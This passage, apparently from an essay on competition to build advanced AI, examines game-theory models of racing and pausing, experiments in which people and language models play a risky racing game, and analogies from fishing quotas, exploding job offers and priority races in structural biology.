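| 10% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | −0.5 | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | −1 | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | −2 | 26% | 51% |

If an agreement only just becomes possible when the danger is 10 percent, each side must therefore be nearly certain that its rival will hold back. Both sides must also believe the danger is that high. If one puts it at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, the second will race, and the first can't count on it to hold back.

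Katzke and Futerman (2025) make a similar argument about countries. People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both assumptions hold, a race also risks war between great powers and loss of control over the AI, so a state that wants to survive has good reason to prefer cooperation.

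*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. Chess champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they aren't in a chess tournament. Grace compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it contains treasure or enemies. Other cities' hurry is a poor reason to join them. The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and not even trying to coordinate.

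Other critics doubt the prize more than they stress the danger. Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line, because knowledge leaks and a leader's progress helps its rivals catch up. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

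Before GPT-5 existed, Scott Alexander made a related case in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten. Electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich, but all developed countries now have them and the balance of power hardly changed. A country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI, just as it might have slightly worse aircraft. The exception is a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so rapidly that a lead of months becomes overwhelming. But then nobody would have time to find and correct the AI's faults between versions, so a developer should worry most about alignment.

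Together these objections challenge the case for racing, which holds only if the prize is decisive and the danger is small. Someone can consistently believe both, but the rapid self-improvement that would make the prize decisive would also make the AI harder to control.

The claim that AI has no finish line is weaker now than when Alexander wrote. He doubted a fast takeoff partly because computing power was often the limiting resource, whereas Amodei now reports that AI is speeding up the work of building its successors. Arbel and Tokson answer that self-improvement would have to be exponential to give a lasting lead, and that limits on hardware and electricity would probably slow it down. Even if they are right, companies may rush, because in Gan's model commercial leadership alone is enough of a prize to make labs hurry.

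Believing that a race exists can also start one. If one country invests heavily because it thinks it is in a race, its rival may take the spending as a sign of hostile intent and invest heavily too. Each round of investment then looks like proof that the race was real.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the last stage of a race, when two rivals can both launch AGI and each expects the other to do so. The winner takes the whole prize, but a disaster harms both equally. Suppose the prize is worth 100, launching costs 10, and the AI has an 85 percent chance of being safe. If a disaster does *D* of harm to each side, a rival that launches first has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 100 − 0.15*D* − 10, or 75 − 0.15*D*, while a rival that lets the other launch has an expected payoff of −0.15*D*.

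| Cost of a disaster | Launch first | Let the rival launch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45 | −30 |
| 500 | 0 | −75 |
| 1,000 | −75 | −150 |

Launching first is better by 75 in every row. Waiting gives no protection, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, so above a cost of 500 both sides would launch even though they expect to lose by it. The paper calls these conditions the suicide region. A bigger disaster makes the region larger because it lowers the expected payoff from launching without making waiting more attractive.

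Beliefs about the probability of disaster affect the decision to launch only at the extremes. With a disaster loss of 1,000, a developer without a rival would launch only if it put the chance of disaster below about 8 percent. A developer that expects its rival to launch would launch first at any estimate up to 90 percent, so evidence that raised its estimate from 10 to 80 percent would not change its decision.

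Fear can even speed up the race if each developer thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a developer still gives its own AI an 85 percent chance of being safe but gives its rival's only 75 percent. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from letting the rival launch is now 250 instead of 150, so the advantage of going first rises from 75 to 175. The paper calls the extra 100 a saviour premium and finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman. Conversely, if the developer thought its rival was more than 7.5 percentage points safer, it would do better to let the rival go first. Evidence about whose AI is safer could therefore matter more than evidence that AI in general is dangerous.

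The paper predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms everyone, would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. The model can't fully support this prediction because it assumes that the other side always launches. A shared shock might also convince each side that the other was ready to stop. If each could count on the other to hold back, waiting would have a payoff of 0, and both would wait at any disaster cost above 500.

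Other models give fear a larger role. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model two rivals who choose between restraint and racing before the race begins. Restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding existential risk to a model of US–China competition could create conditions for cooperation.

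### When self-interest would lead countries to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for two countries to choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Each country either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. A country that pauses can still win later. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe means a loss of *C* for each country.

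Suppose two countries are equally matched, and losing without a disaster is worth nothing to either. If both race or both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Under one of the paper's settings for how much speed matters, a country that races while its rival pauses has an 82 percent chance of winning.

- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Pausing is better once *C* exceeds about 1.6.
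- If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better once *C* exceeds about 8.9.

A country should race if it thinks a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, it should do whatever its rival does, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races, because it still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely and pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. In the suicide region, by contrast, holding back does not reduce the danger.

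Beliefs about the prize move both thresholds.

| What the countries believe | A joint pause can last above | Pausing alone pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing; a racer beats a pausing rival 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning; racer wins 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing; racer wins 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A country may therefore become willing to pause if it learns that losing would be bearable or that speed matters less to winning than it thought, even if it is no more afraid of AI than before.

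A lead can make a joint pause harder or easier to reach, depending on the cost. Suppose one country would win 73 percent of the time if both made the same choice. A joint pause then becomes possible only when the cost is above 2.8, because the country behind has more to gain from racing. But when the cost is above 4.3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the follower then does best to pause too. Between evenly matched rivals, the race can persist until the cost reaches 8.9.

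The two models disagree less than their conclusions suggest. At the same 15 percent danger, the payoffs in the suicide-region example would also support joint restraint once the loss from a disaster was 5 times the value of the prize, provided each side could count on the other to hold back. In Roussel and colleagues' model the threshold is 1.6 times, mainly because a country that pauses keeps its chance of winning. The models differ more in timing, since one describes rivals that can still choose restraint and the other describes a developer that is sure its rival is about to launch. Alarming evidence should therefore do more to encourage restraint early in a race than at the end.

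Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern is growing. They cite open letters, the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023, and polling in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the thresholds depend on how governments weigh a catastrophe against the prize, which none of this evidence measures. Hegseth's statement suggests that at least one senior official puts more weight on the prize. The model also ends when one country succeeds. If the loser could still build an unsafe system, a careful winner would be less protected than in the model.

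### Testing the effect of risk on people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people race less when racing is more dangerous. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 people finished. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

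Unsafe choices put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows the share of unsafe choices, with the first round excluded for people. The second row is a prediction from evolutionary game theory, which assumes that strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population.

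| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% | Change from 10% to 90% risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 |
| Theoretical prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | −97.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 |
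| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 |

People responded weakly to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and they found no detectable difference. Unsafe choices were about eight percentage points more common when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but the researchers added that group later and drew it from a different mix of countries. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk.

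The rules of the game may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize instead of half of it. Even in the most dangerous group, that choice adds only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. A sensible player could therefore take some risk at every level of danger. The theoretical prediction leaves out this option because it allows only four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after a fixed opening.

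The rival's behaviour predicted players' choices much better than the level of risk did. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. There is weaker evidence that falling behind, which the study's title stresses, affected choices. That effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses, and there only for rounds after both players had chosen safety. All these findings come from analyses that weren't planned in advance, and they don't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

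The language models responded to danger in different ways. The three Gemini models took fewer risks as the danger rose, while the two GPT models hardly changed their behavior. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost always at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Each figure in the table comes from only ten races, and most of these models are small, cheap versions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. The wording of the instructions also had large effects. Describing a company's executive as keen on risk instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models tested this way.

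These results give reason to doubt that stronger warnings alone would slow a race between people. Many participants took the risk even though they knew exactly how large it was and would have borne the loss themselves. AI developers disagree about the danger and would share the harm with everyone else, so the danger should deter them even less. But the players risked about £2 and might have behaved differently with a company or a life at stake. The experiment also varied only the danger, so it can't show whether people would have slowed down for a smaller prize.

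## Giving each competitor a secure share: fishing quotas

Fishing regulators have changed the incentive to hurry, although the sea itself is as dangerous as before. For decades, many of them protected fish stocks by limiting a fleet's total annual catch and closing the season once the boats reached the limit. No boat had a right to a set share of the total, so each crew tried to catch as much as it could before the closure. This is called the race to fish, and a very short season of this kind is called a derby.

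Alaska's halibut fishery became the best-known case. Its season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to 25 in 1980 and two or three by the late 1980s, when thousands of boats took part (Kotlarov, 2018, *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*). Clem Tillion, a retired fisherman, told Jiang (2019) that on derby days crews went out whatever the weather, even if they were ill or the boat was in poor shape. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee recalled the halibut season shrinking from 60 days to six within about ten years. During that time, the fleet lost nine boats and three people in one storm (openparliament.ca).

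### Why a day in port cost fish

To see why the seasons kept shrinking, suppose 100 boats each catch 2 tonnes a day, and the regulator closes the season once they have caught 1,000 tonnes in total. The season lasts five days and each boat catches 10 tonnes. A skipper who waits out one stormy day catches only about 8 tonnes, and the other boats catch the rest. If all 100 boats stayed in port that day, each would still catch 10 tonnes, because the fish would be there the next day.

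Now suppose one skipper buys an engine and gear that double the boat's daily catch. That boat lands nearly 20 tonnes, so the others have good reason to copy it. Once they all have, the season lasts two and a half days and each boat lands 10 tonnes again, but its owner has the new equipment to pay for. A crew that stays in port on a stormy day now loses 4 tonnes of catch instead of 2, so being careful means a larger loss as the race speeds up.

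Regulators first tried to slow the fishing down. *A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022) lists limits on the number of licences, the length, tonnage and horsepower of vessels, the type and amount of gear, days at sea, electronics, and even crew size. Owners then spent their money on whatever the rules did not limit. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives the example of owners who could not build longer boats, so they built wider ones or fitted stronger engines. Where the rules limited fishing days, owners increased what a boat could catch in a day. This is displacement, and navies responded in much the same way to treaty limits on battleships.

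Some governments also paid owners to retire their boats. With fewer boats, each remaining crew earned more, which gave it the money and a reason to expand. FAO concludes that such measures reduce a fleet's fishing capacity only in the short term, because the incentive to catch the fish first remains.

Splitting the season didn't remove that incentive either. When the Gulf of Mexico's red snapper season closed after 52 days in 1995, managers divided the next year's catch limit between two seasons. Later they opened the fishery for about 10 to 15 days at the start of each month, and crews raced to catch fish during each opening.

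### How an individual quota works

An individual quota replaces the common pool with separate shares. Fisheries managers also call this system catch shares. In a typical programme:

1. Managers set a total catch for the year, low enough to protect the stock.
2. Each holder owns a fixed percentage of that total, usually based on past catches.
3. The percentage gives the holder a weight of fish for the year, so 1 percent of 1,000 tonnes is 10 tonnes.
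4. The holder can catch that weight at any time in a long season, and can often sell or lease the right to someone else.
5. Officials deduct each catch from the holder's account. A boat that has used up its quota must stop or obtain more.

*Slowing the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) credits the idea to the economist Francis Christy, who proposed it more than 40 years earlier. Iceland, New Zealand, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands adopted quotas in the 1980s, and the United States soon followed.

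In the invented fleet, a skipper with a 1 percent share who waits out a storm still has 10 tonnes to catch the next day. Crews still compete to fish cheaply and to sell when prices are high, but a faster boat can no longer take another boat's share. Waiting out the storm is now the better choice whatever the other boats do, as in the version of the two-developer game with both payoffs changed.

Pfeiffer and colleagues describe the change as a fall in the opportunity cost of safety, the income a crew gives up by taking a precaution. During a race, a crew that waits for better weather loses fish to its rivals, but under a quota it bears only the cost of leaving the boat and crew idle for a day. In this theory, fishermen take more precautions because each one costs them less, even though their taste for risk hasn't changed.

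The researchers used records of when boats left port to estimate this trade-off, measured as the extra revenue a crew would have to expect before it would start a trip on a windy day. For small scallop boats on the Atlantic coast, the figure was about $2,300 before quotas. It fell to about $1,500 during a two-year transition, when managers set catch limits for the whole fleet every three months and closed the fishery once boats reached them. Under individual quotas, which let crews wait for better weather, it rose to about $6,000. For boats catching Pacific whiting, it rose from about $3,900 to $14,300.

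### Whether crews stayed in port

The clearest evidence comes from the fishery for sablefish, a valuable deep-water fish, off the US West Coast. In the late 1990s the main season lasted only five to ten days. When full individual quotas began in 2001, the season grew to two and a half months, and by 2004 it lasted seven. *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (Pfeiffer and Gratz, 2016) found that the average yearly rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent. The fishery's rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 percent, according to *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016), an article by NOAA Fisheries, the US government's fisheries agency.

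In the later study, Pfeiffer and colleagues found a smaller effect. They compared the change in the quota fleet with the change among sablefish boats outside the programme, which helps to rule out other causes such as a run of calm years. They estimated that the share of trips that began on windy days fell by about 40 percent, which is still a large change and is the safer figure to rely on.

In 1996 Congress banned new quota programmes for several years, which happened to create another test. Managers responded from 1997 by keeping a short derby and dividing the leftover fish among the boats for a second season later in the year, so the same fleet raced in one season and had secure shares in the other. In the second season, the rate of windy trips was about 70 percent lower than expected from the derby and the comparison fleet. The boats and crews were largely the same in both seasons, so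 a change in who fished is unlikely to explain the difference.

Pfeiffer and colleagues studied eight US fisheries. They counted a day as windy if the average wind speed at the port of departure passed a threshold that ranged from 6 metres per second in the Gulf of Mexico to 10 in Alaska. The table combines the two Gulf fisheries in one row because many boats catch both kinds of fish on the same trip.

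| Fishery | Days open per year, before and after quotas | Boats, before and after | Share of trips on windy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16, then 229 | 188, then 72 | 44% lower |
| West Coast sablefish | 8, then 214 | 152, then 91 | 40% lower |
| Gulf red snapper, and grouper and tilefish | 99, then 365 (snapper); 365 throughout (grouper and tilefish) | 240, then 232; 550, then 324 | About a third lower |
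| Atlantic scallops, small boats | 365 throughout | 285, then 128 | 24% lower |
| Alaska red king crab | 4.5, then 93 | 243, then 70 | No clear change |
| Pacific whiting | 161, then 199 | 34, then 23 | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365 throughout | 114, then 77 | More than 50% higher |

Windy trips became less common mainly where a derby had been intense and the season then grew much longer. But the researchers found no suitable comparison for the Alaskan crab fisheries, so those two rows show only a change over time. In the Gulf and in the groundfish fishery, the quota boats and the comparison boats may already have been on different trends before quotas began. In most of the fisheries, the results hardly changed when the researchers counted only boats that fished both before and after quotas, so the improvement doesn't seem to come just from reckless crews leaving.

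Wind is also only a proxy for harm, but a reasonable one, because severe weather contributed to 61 percent of fatal vessel accidents in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Most of the evidence on deaths and rescues themselves comes from comparing the periods before and after quotas. Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* reports that deaths and Coast Guard rescues in the halibut fishery fell sharply after quotas began in 1995. But a 1988 law had already required safety training and emergency equipment on fishing boats nationwide, so quotas can't be credited with every life saved since.

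### Whether seasons grew longer

In a single year, Alaska's halibut season went from two or three 24-hour openings to eight months. The Federal Register (1995) gives the new dates as 15 March to 15 November, except in the area off the US West Coast, which had no individual quotas and kept its one-day openings. Decades later, the witness in Canada said halibut crews further south still had ten-hour openings and found them extremely unsafe.

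Halibut might have been an unusually favourable case. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, therefore matched each of 39 US fisheries that had adopted quotas with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in each pair. On average, quota fleets took about one month longer to bring in 80 percent of the year's catch (Birkenbach, *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”*). This change is much smaller than the one in halibut, partly because some of the 39 fisheries had never had a single big derby.

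Two neighbouring fisheries in the south-eastern United States show the difference in practice. Boats in the Gulf of Mexico and the South Atlantic are alike, use the same gear, catch the same kinds of fish and sell in the same markets, but only the Gulf has individual quotas for its main species. *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes* (Liese and Crosson, 2023) describes the 2020 season for golden tilefish. Gulf boats could catch it all year. In the South Atlantic, managers closed the longline fishery on 18 February, reopened it for nine days in March, and then closed it until the next year. They had limited each longline trip to 4,000 pounds of fish, but crews could still race by making more trips.

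Liese and Crosson estimate that the South Atlantic fleet lost almost all its potential profit to lower prices and wasted fuel. The gap between the South Atlantic and Gulf fisheries came to about 30 percent of revenue. Differences in the fishing grounds could explain some of this gap, since the Gulf is larger and has a wider, shallower shelf.

### Where quotas failed to slow the boats

The groundfish trawl fishery, where windy trips became more common, had no derby even before individual quotas. Until 2011, boats had a catch limit for each species every two months, which spread their trips across the year. Individual quotas removed those limits. Crews then packed their groundfish trips into fewer days at sea, which saved money but left them less choice about the weather.

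Many of these crews also fished for Dungeness crab, shrimp and salmon, where nobody had a secure share, and KQED names Dungeness crab among the fisheries that still ran as derbies. A boat with a guaranteed share of groundfish but not of crab does best to plan its year around crab. Pfeiffer and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation, though eight fisheries are too few to test it formally. If they are right, ending the race for groundfish gave crews more time to race for other species.

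Pressure to move on to other fisheries may also explain the two fisheries with no clear change. Many whiting boats leave for Alaska after a few months to catch pollock, and king crab crews want to finish before they start on snow crab. Petesch and Pfeiffer (2019), in *Impacts of Rationalization on Exposure to High Winds in Alaska’s Crab Fisheries*, found that fishing for king crab in high winds increased because the season, which had once ended after a few days in October, now ran into the winter, when winds are stronger.

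Quotas can even speed up fishing for particular species. Birkenbach and colleagues found that the season became shorter in a handful of the 39 fisheries, mostly for cheaper fish that boats catch alongside more valuable ones. Crews seem to land the cheap fish quickly so that they can take their time over the valuable ones. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, a later study of the same fisheries by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, found a similar pattern in the prices crews received per pound. Prices tended to rise where buyers wanted fresh fish, but some species fell in price while a more valuable one from the same waters rose.

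FAO warns that displacement can happen on a larger scale if a government introduces quotas in one fishery after another, because boats that leave the first may move to the next and make its race worse. Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore advise managers to consider all the fisheries a boat takes part in. They think safety comes mainly from flexibility about when to fish, and quotas are one way to provide it. The old two-month limits on groundfish had also kept down the number of trips in windy weather, but they made fishing less profitable.

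### Who gets the shares

The most persistent objection to quotas is that they make a public resource the property of a few. After New England introduced catch shares for groundfish, the number of boats fell from 601 to 450, and about 85 percent of earnings went to 20 percent of fishing operations, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). The article doesn't give the earlier distribution of earnings, so we can't tell how much of that concentration came from quotas. But the number of boats also fell in all eight fisheries that Pfeiffer and colleagues studied, and the king crab fleet lost more than two thirds of its boats.

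The quotas were partly meant to reduce the number of boats, since the race had produced far more than the catch required. The harm falls on people who receive nothing when an owner sells, including crews who lose their jobs and newcomers who must buy quota to enter. Linda Behnken, who heads an association of Alaskan longline fishermen, told Mongabay that quotas are "great for the people who hold the quota", but that their cost makes entry very difficult for coastal residents with little capital. Halibut quota in much of Alaska then cost about $60 a pound. Kotlarov adds that research has linked the Alaskan programme to the decline of remote fishing communities.

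Defenders reply that careful rules can limit concentration. In Alaska, with few exceptions, only individuals may buy halibut and sablefish quota, owners may not lease it out, and caps limit how much one person may own or one boat may catch. The West Coast sablefish programme allows no more than three permits on a boat. These rules preserve smaller businesses, but they also stop some efficient owners from expanding.

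There is also some evidence that those who remain share the income more equally. *The distributional outcomes of rights-based management in fisheries* reports that inequality in payments to workers and vessel owners declined after quotas, although average daily pay fell slightly. The daily pay figures leave out people who no longer had a job on a boat. Birkenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their own results don't settle the question of fairness.

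The way regulators hand out shares can also start a new race. Shares are usually based on past catches, so anyone who expects a quota programme has a reason to catch more before it begins. The number of small scallop boats on the Atlantic coast rose from 240 in 2002 to nearly 600 in 2006, as owners tried to qualify for a share. Regulators responded with a cut-off date that excluded most of the boats that had entered from 2004 to 2007. AI developers would have the same reason to expand early if they expected a future agreement to allocate computing power or revenue by company size.

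### The conditions for a secure share

Fishing quotas depend on four conditions, and AI development meets them only in part.

- The prize must be divisible. A hundred boats can each take a hundredth of the halibut, and a boat's share keeps most of its value if another boat lands its fish first. AI companies could divide revenue in this way, as some proposals for sharing the gains from AI suggest, but nobody can split a decisive military advantage into equal shares that are each worth having.
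- Someone must set a total and enforce it. FAO doubts that quotas suit stocks that vary greatly from year to year, such as shrimp, because regulators struggle to find the right total. In AI, no authority can impose a worldwide limit, and experts disagree about how much development would be safe.
- Officials must be able to count what each competitor takes. Boats can cheat by landing fish at remote docks or throwing less valuable fish overboard, so the West Coast trawl programme monitors every boat at sea. Computing power may be the easiest thing to count in AI, but a quota on it would resemble a limit on fishing days, since developers could respond by getting more capability out of each chip.
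- Outsiders must be few, or the holders' restraint simply leaves more for others. Alaska's halibut and sablefish quotas came after the United States had closed its waters to foreign fleets in 1976. Only a few companies now build the most capable AI, but dozens of others are trying to catch up, and no government has authority over both the American and the Chinese ones.

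## Making small leads pay less: job offers, scientific credit and stock trading

Many prizes, unlike a catch of fish, can't be divided into shares. Only one hospital can hire a given doctor, and only one laboratory can be the first to publish a discovery. But a norm or a rule can reduce the reward for being slightly ahead of a rival. In the two-developer game, this means lowering the payoff of 4 that a fast developer gets against a careful one.

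### Job offers that explode

An exploding offer is a job offer that the candidate must accept or refuse at once, usually before other employers have made theirs. Suppose a middling hospital makes one to a promising student a month before anybody else is hiring. She might get something better by waiting, but she might also get nothing, so she accepts. A better hospital that meant to hire her makes its own offers two months early the next year, and the middling hospital responds by making its offers three months early. Economists call this unravelling. Employers end up choosing people they know little about, and candidates commit before seeing the alternatives.

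In *Market Culture*, Niederle and Roth (2009) describe how this happened in American gastroenterology. From 1986 until the mid-1990s, hospitals filled their specialist training posts a year before the jobs began, through a match, a clearinghouse that pairs candidates with programmes according to their rankings of one another. After the match collapsed, hospitals turned to exploding offers and eventually hired almost two years ahead, while candidates were still in general medical training. They also recruited more from doctors who already worked nearby.

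Many programme directors wanted to hire later but feared that their rivals wouldn't wait. Debbie Proctor, the gastroenterologist who led the effort to restore the match, was answering three or four emails a day, many from directors who wanted to be sure their competitors wouldn't cheat. She took this to mean "if they cheat, then I will too". Directors who would wait if they could trust their rivals are in a stag hunt.

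American universities already had a way to make waiting safer. Since the mid-1960s, the Council of Graduate Schools (CGS) has tried to give applicants until 15 April to answer offers of financial support. Its board approved the current wording of the April 15 resolution on 10 April 2026, according to CGS's *April 15 Text of Resolution* (2026). Under the text in CGS's *Sign Onto the April 15 Resolution*, a university that sets an earlier deadline violates the resolution's intent, and a student who accepts early may still withdraw. CGS encourages her to tell the programme soon, as a courtesy, but she doesn't have to decline formally until at least 15 April. After that date, she can still withdraw if she informs the programme in writing.

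The council used to require a student who still held an acceptance after 15 April to get a written release from the university before she could accept another offer (older version quoted in Niederle and Roth 2004, a working paper also called *Market Culture*). It dropped that requirement in autumn 2020, although the version in CGS (2025) still asked students who withdrew before the deadline to resign in writing. Niederle and Roth noted that the old rule discouraged departments from making new offers after 15 April, so departments may now have more to gain from poaching students late.

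The resolution covers financial support but not admission, and it applies only to universities that sign it. A department can still press a student for an early answer, but it gains little by doing so because she can accept and later leave for a better offer.

### Testing the freedom to withdraw

Graduate admissions differ from other job markets in many ways, so the long life of the resolution doesn't prove that it prevents unravelling. Niederle and Roth therefore built small markets in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, where students played five firms and six applicants. Firms' quality ranged from 1 to 5 and applicants' from 1 to 6. A firm and the applicant it hired each earned the product of their qualities, so the best possible pair earned 30 points each. Anyone without a partner earned nothing.

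Each market lasted nine periods. An applicant's quality depended on three random scores, which firms learned in periods one, four and seven. A firm that hired before period seven was therefore partly guessing. Different groups played under different rules:

- **Exploding offers:** Firms could demand an immediate answer, and acceptances were binding.
- **Open offers only:** Applicants could hold an offer until the last period, and acceptances were binding.
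- **Withdrawal:** Firms could demand an immediate answer, but an applicant who had accepted could leave for a better offer at a cost of one point.

Every group played 20 markets in a row. The timing of hiring hardly differed between groups in the first five, but the differences grew as players gained experience. The table shows the last five markets.

| | Exploding offers | Open offers only | Withdrawal for one point |
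|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with a lasting acceptance before period seven | 100% | 23% | 40% |
| Final offers by the two best firms that came in period seven or later | About 20% | 88% | 90% |
| Total value of matches, as a share of the maximum | 93% | 96% | 98% |

The shares in the last row look close together because even random matching would have achieved 75 percent. Of the possible improvement over random matching, the groups with exploding offers achieved 72 percent, those with open offers 84 percent, and those with withdrawal 92 percent. The withdrawal figure leaves out one session in which an applicant never accepted an offer. With that session included, the advantage of withdrawal over exploding offers falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect on timing is much clearer than the effect on value.

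Exploding offers were still allowed in the withdrawal groups, and most firms kept making them, but they stopped doing harm because applicants could back out after accepting. An applicant of quality 4 who accepts an offer from the firm of quality 2 earns 8 points. If the firm of quality 4 makes an offer later, she can switch and earn 16, or 15 after the penalty. The weaker firm therefore gains nothing by hurrying, and the stronger firm can wait until it knows more.

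Some players lost from the change. The second-weakest firm earned 45 percent more with exploding offers than with open ones, because it sometimes hired an applicant it could not have attracted later. The best firm earned 16 percent less. Among applicants, the two best did worse with exploding offers and one middling applicant did much better. Niederle and Roth think this is one reason employers in an unravelled market find it hard to agree on a remedy.

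### When students and doctors can say no

All four of the main gastroenterology organisations adopted a resolution, modelled on that of the graduate schools, that let applicants who had accepted an early offer withdraw from it and enter the new match. The match took place in June 2006, a year before the jobs began. Of the 154 eligible programmes, 121 took part, and they filled 98 percent of the positions they offered through it. Participation rose the following year.

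This is good evidence that the reform as a whole worked, but the reform combined a right to resign with a new clearinghouse, and there was no comparison group. Niederle and Roth argue that the specialty needed both. In the 1940s, hospitals tried to keep residency offers open longer without a clearinghouse. A hospital couldn't exceed its number of posts, so it had to wait for one candidate to refuse before approaching the next, and time ran out. Universities can make many offers at once because admitting slightly too many or too few graduate students does little harm.

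The right to withdraw also helps only those willing to use it. Law students applying to clerk for American federal judges almost never go back on a promise to a judge. In 2002 a large majority of federal appellate judges voted to stop hiring second-year students and to wait until after Labor Day 2003 to hire from the third year. Hiring did move later, at least for the first four years, but there was a good deal of cheating on the exact opening time, and more judges demanded an answer on the spot. When applicants were surveyed about when they had accepted an offer, the most common answer was the first permitted day. Judges could still gain as much by making an early offer, and the race shrank to a few hours, much as the halibut race had shrunk to a day or two.

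Niederle and Roth had similar doubts about orthopaedic surgery, a small field where a young surgeon might be unable to break a promise to a senior surgeon she will keep meeting. They thought its professional bodies might do better to stop employers from making exploding offers. Clinical neuropsychologists rejected a right to withdraw because they found breaking an agreement repugnant.

### What the rush to publish does to science

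Scientists compete for priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first. Fear of being scooped, or having a rival publish the same result before them, could make them careless, but carelessness is hard to measure across projects that have little in common.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biology, where they could judge the quality of work separately from its importance. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and place the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of how sharp the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. Hill and Stein measured a project's potential by predicting its citations from what scientists knew before they started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

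They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 60 percent (four percentage points) more likely to be in a priority race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

The difficulty of working on important proteins seems to explain only a small part of the quality gap. Adjusting for protein size, which predicts difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also studied publicly funded groups whose mission is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers about only a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to worry about priority. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on less promising ones, whereas other scientists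 spent less time on the promising ones.

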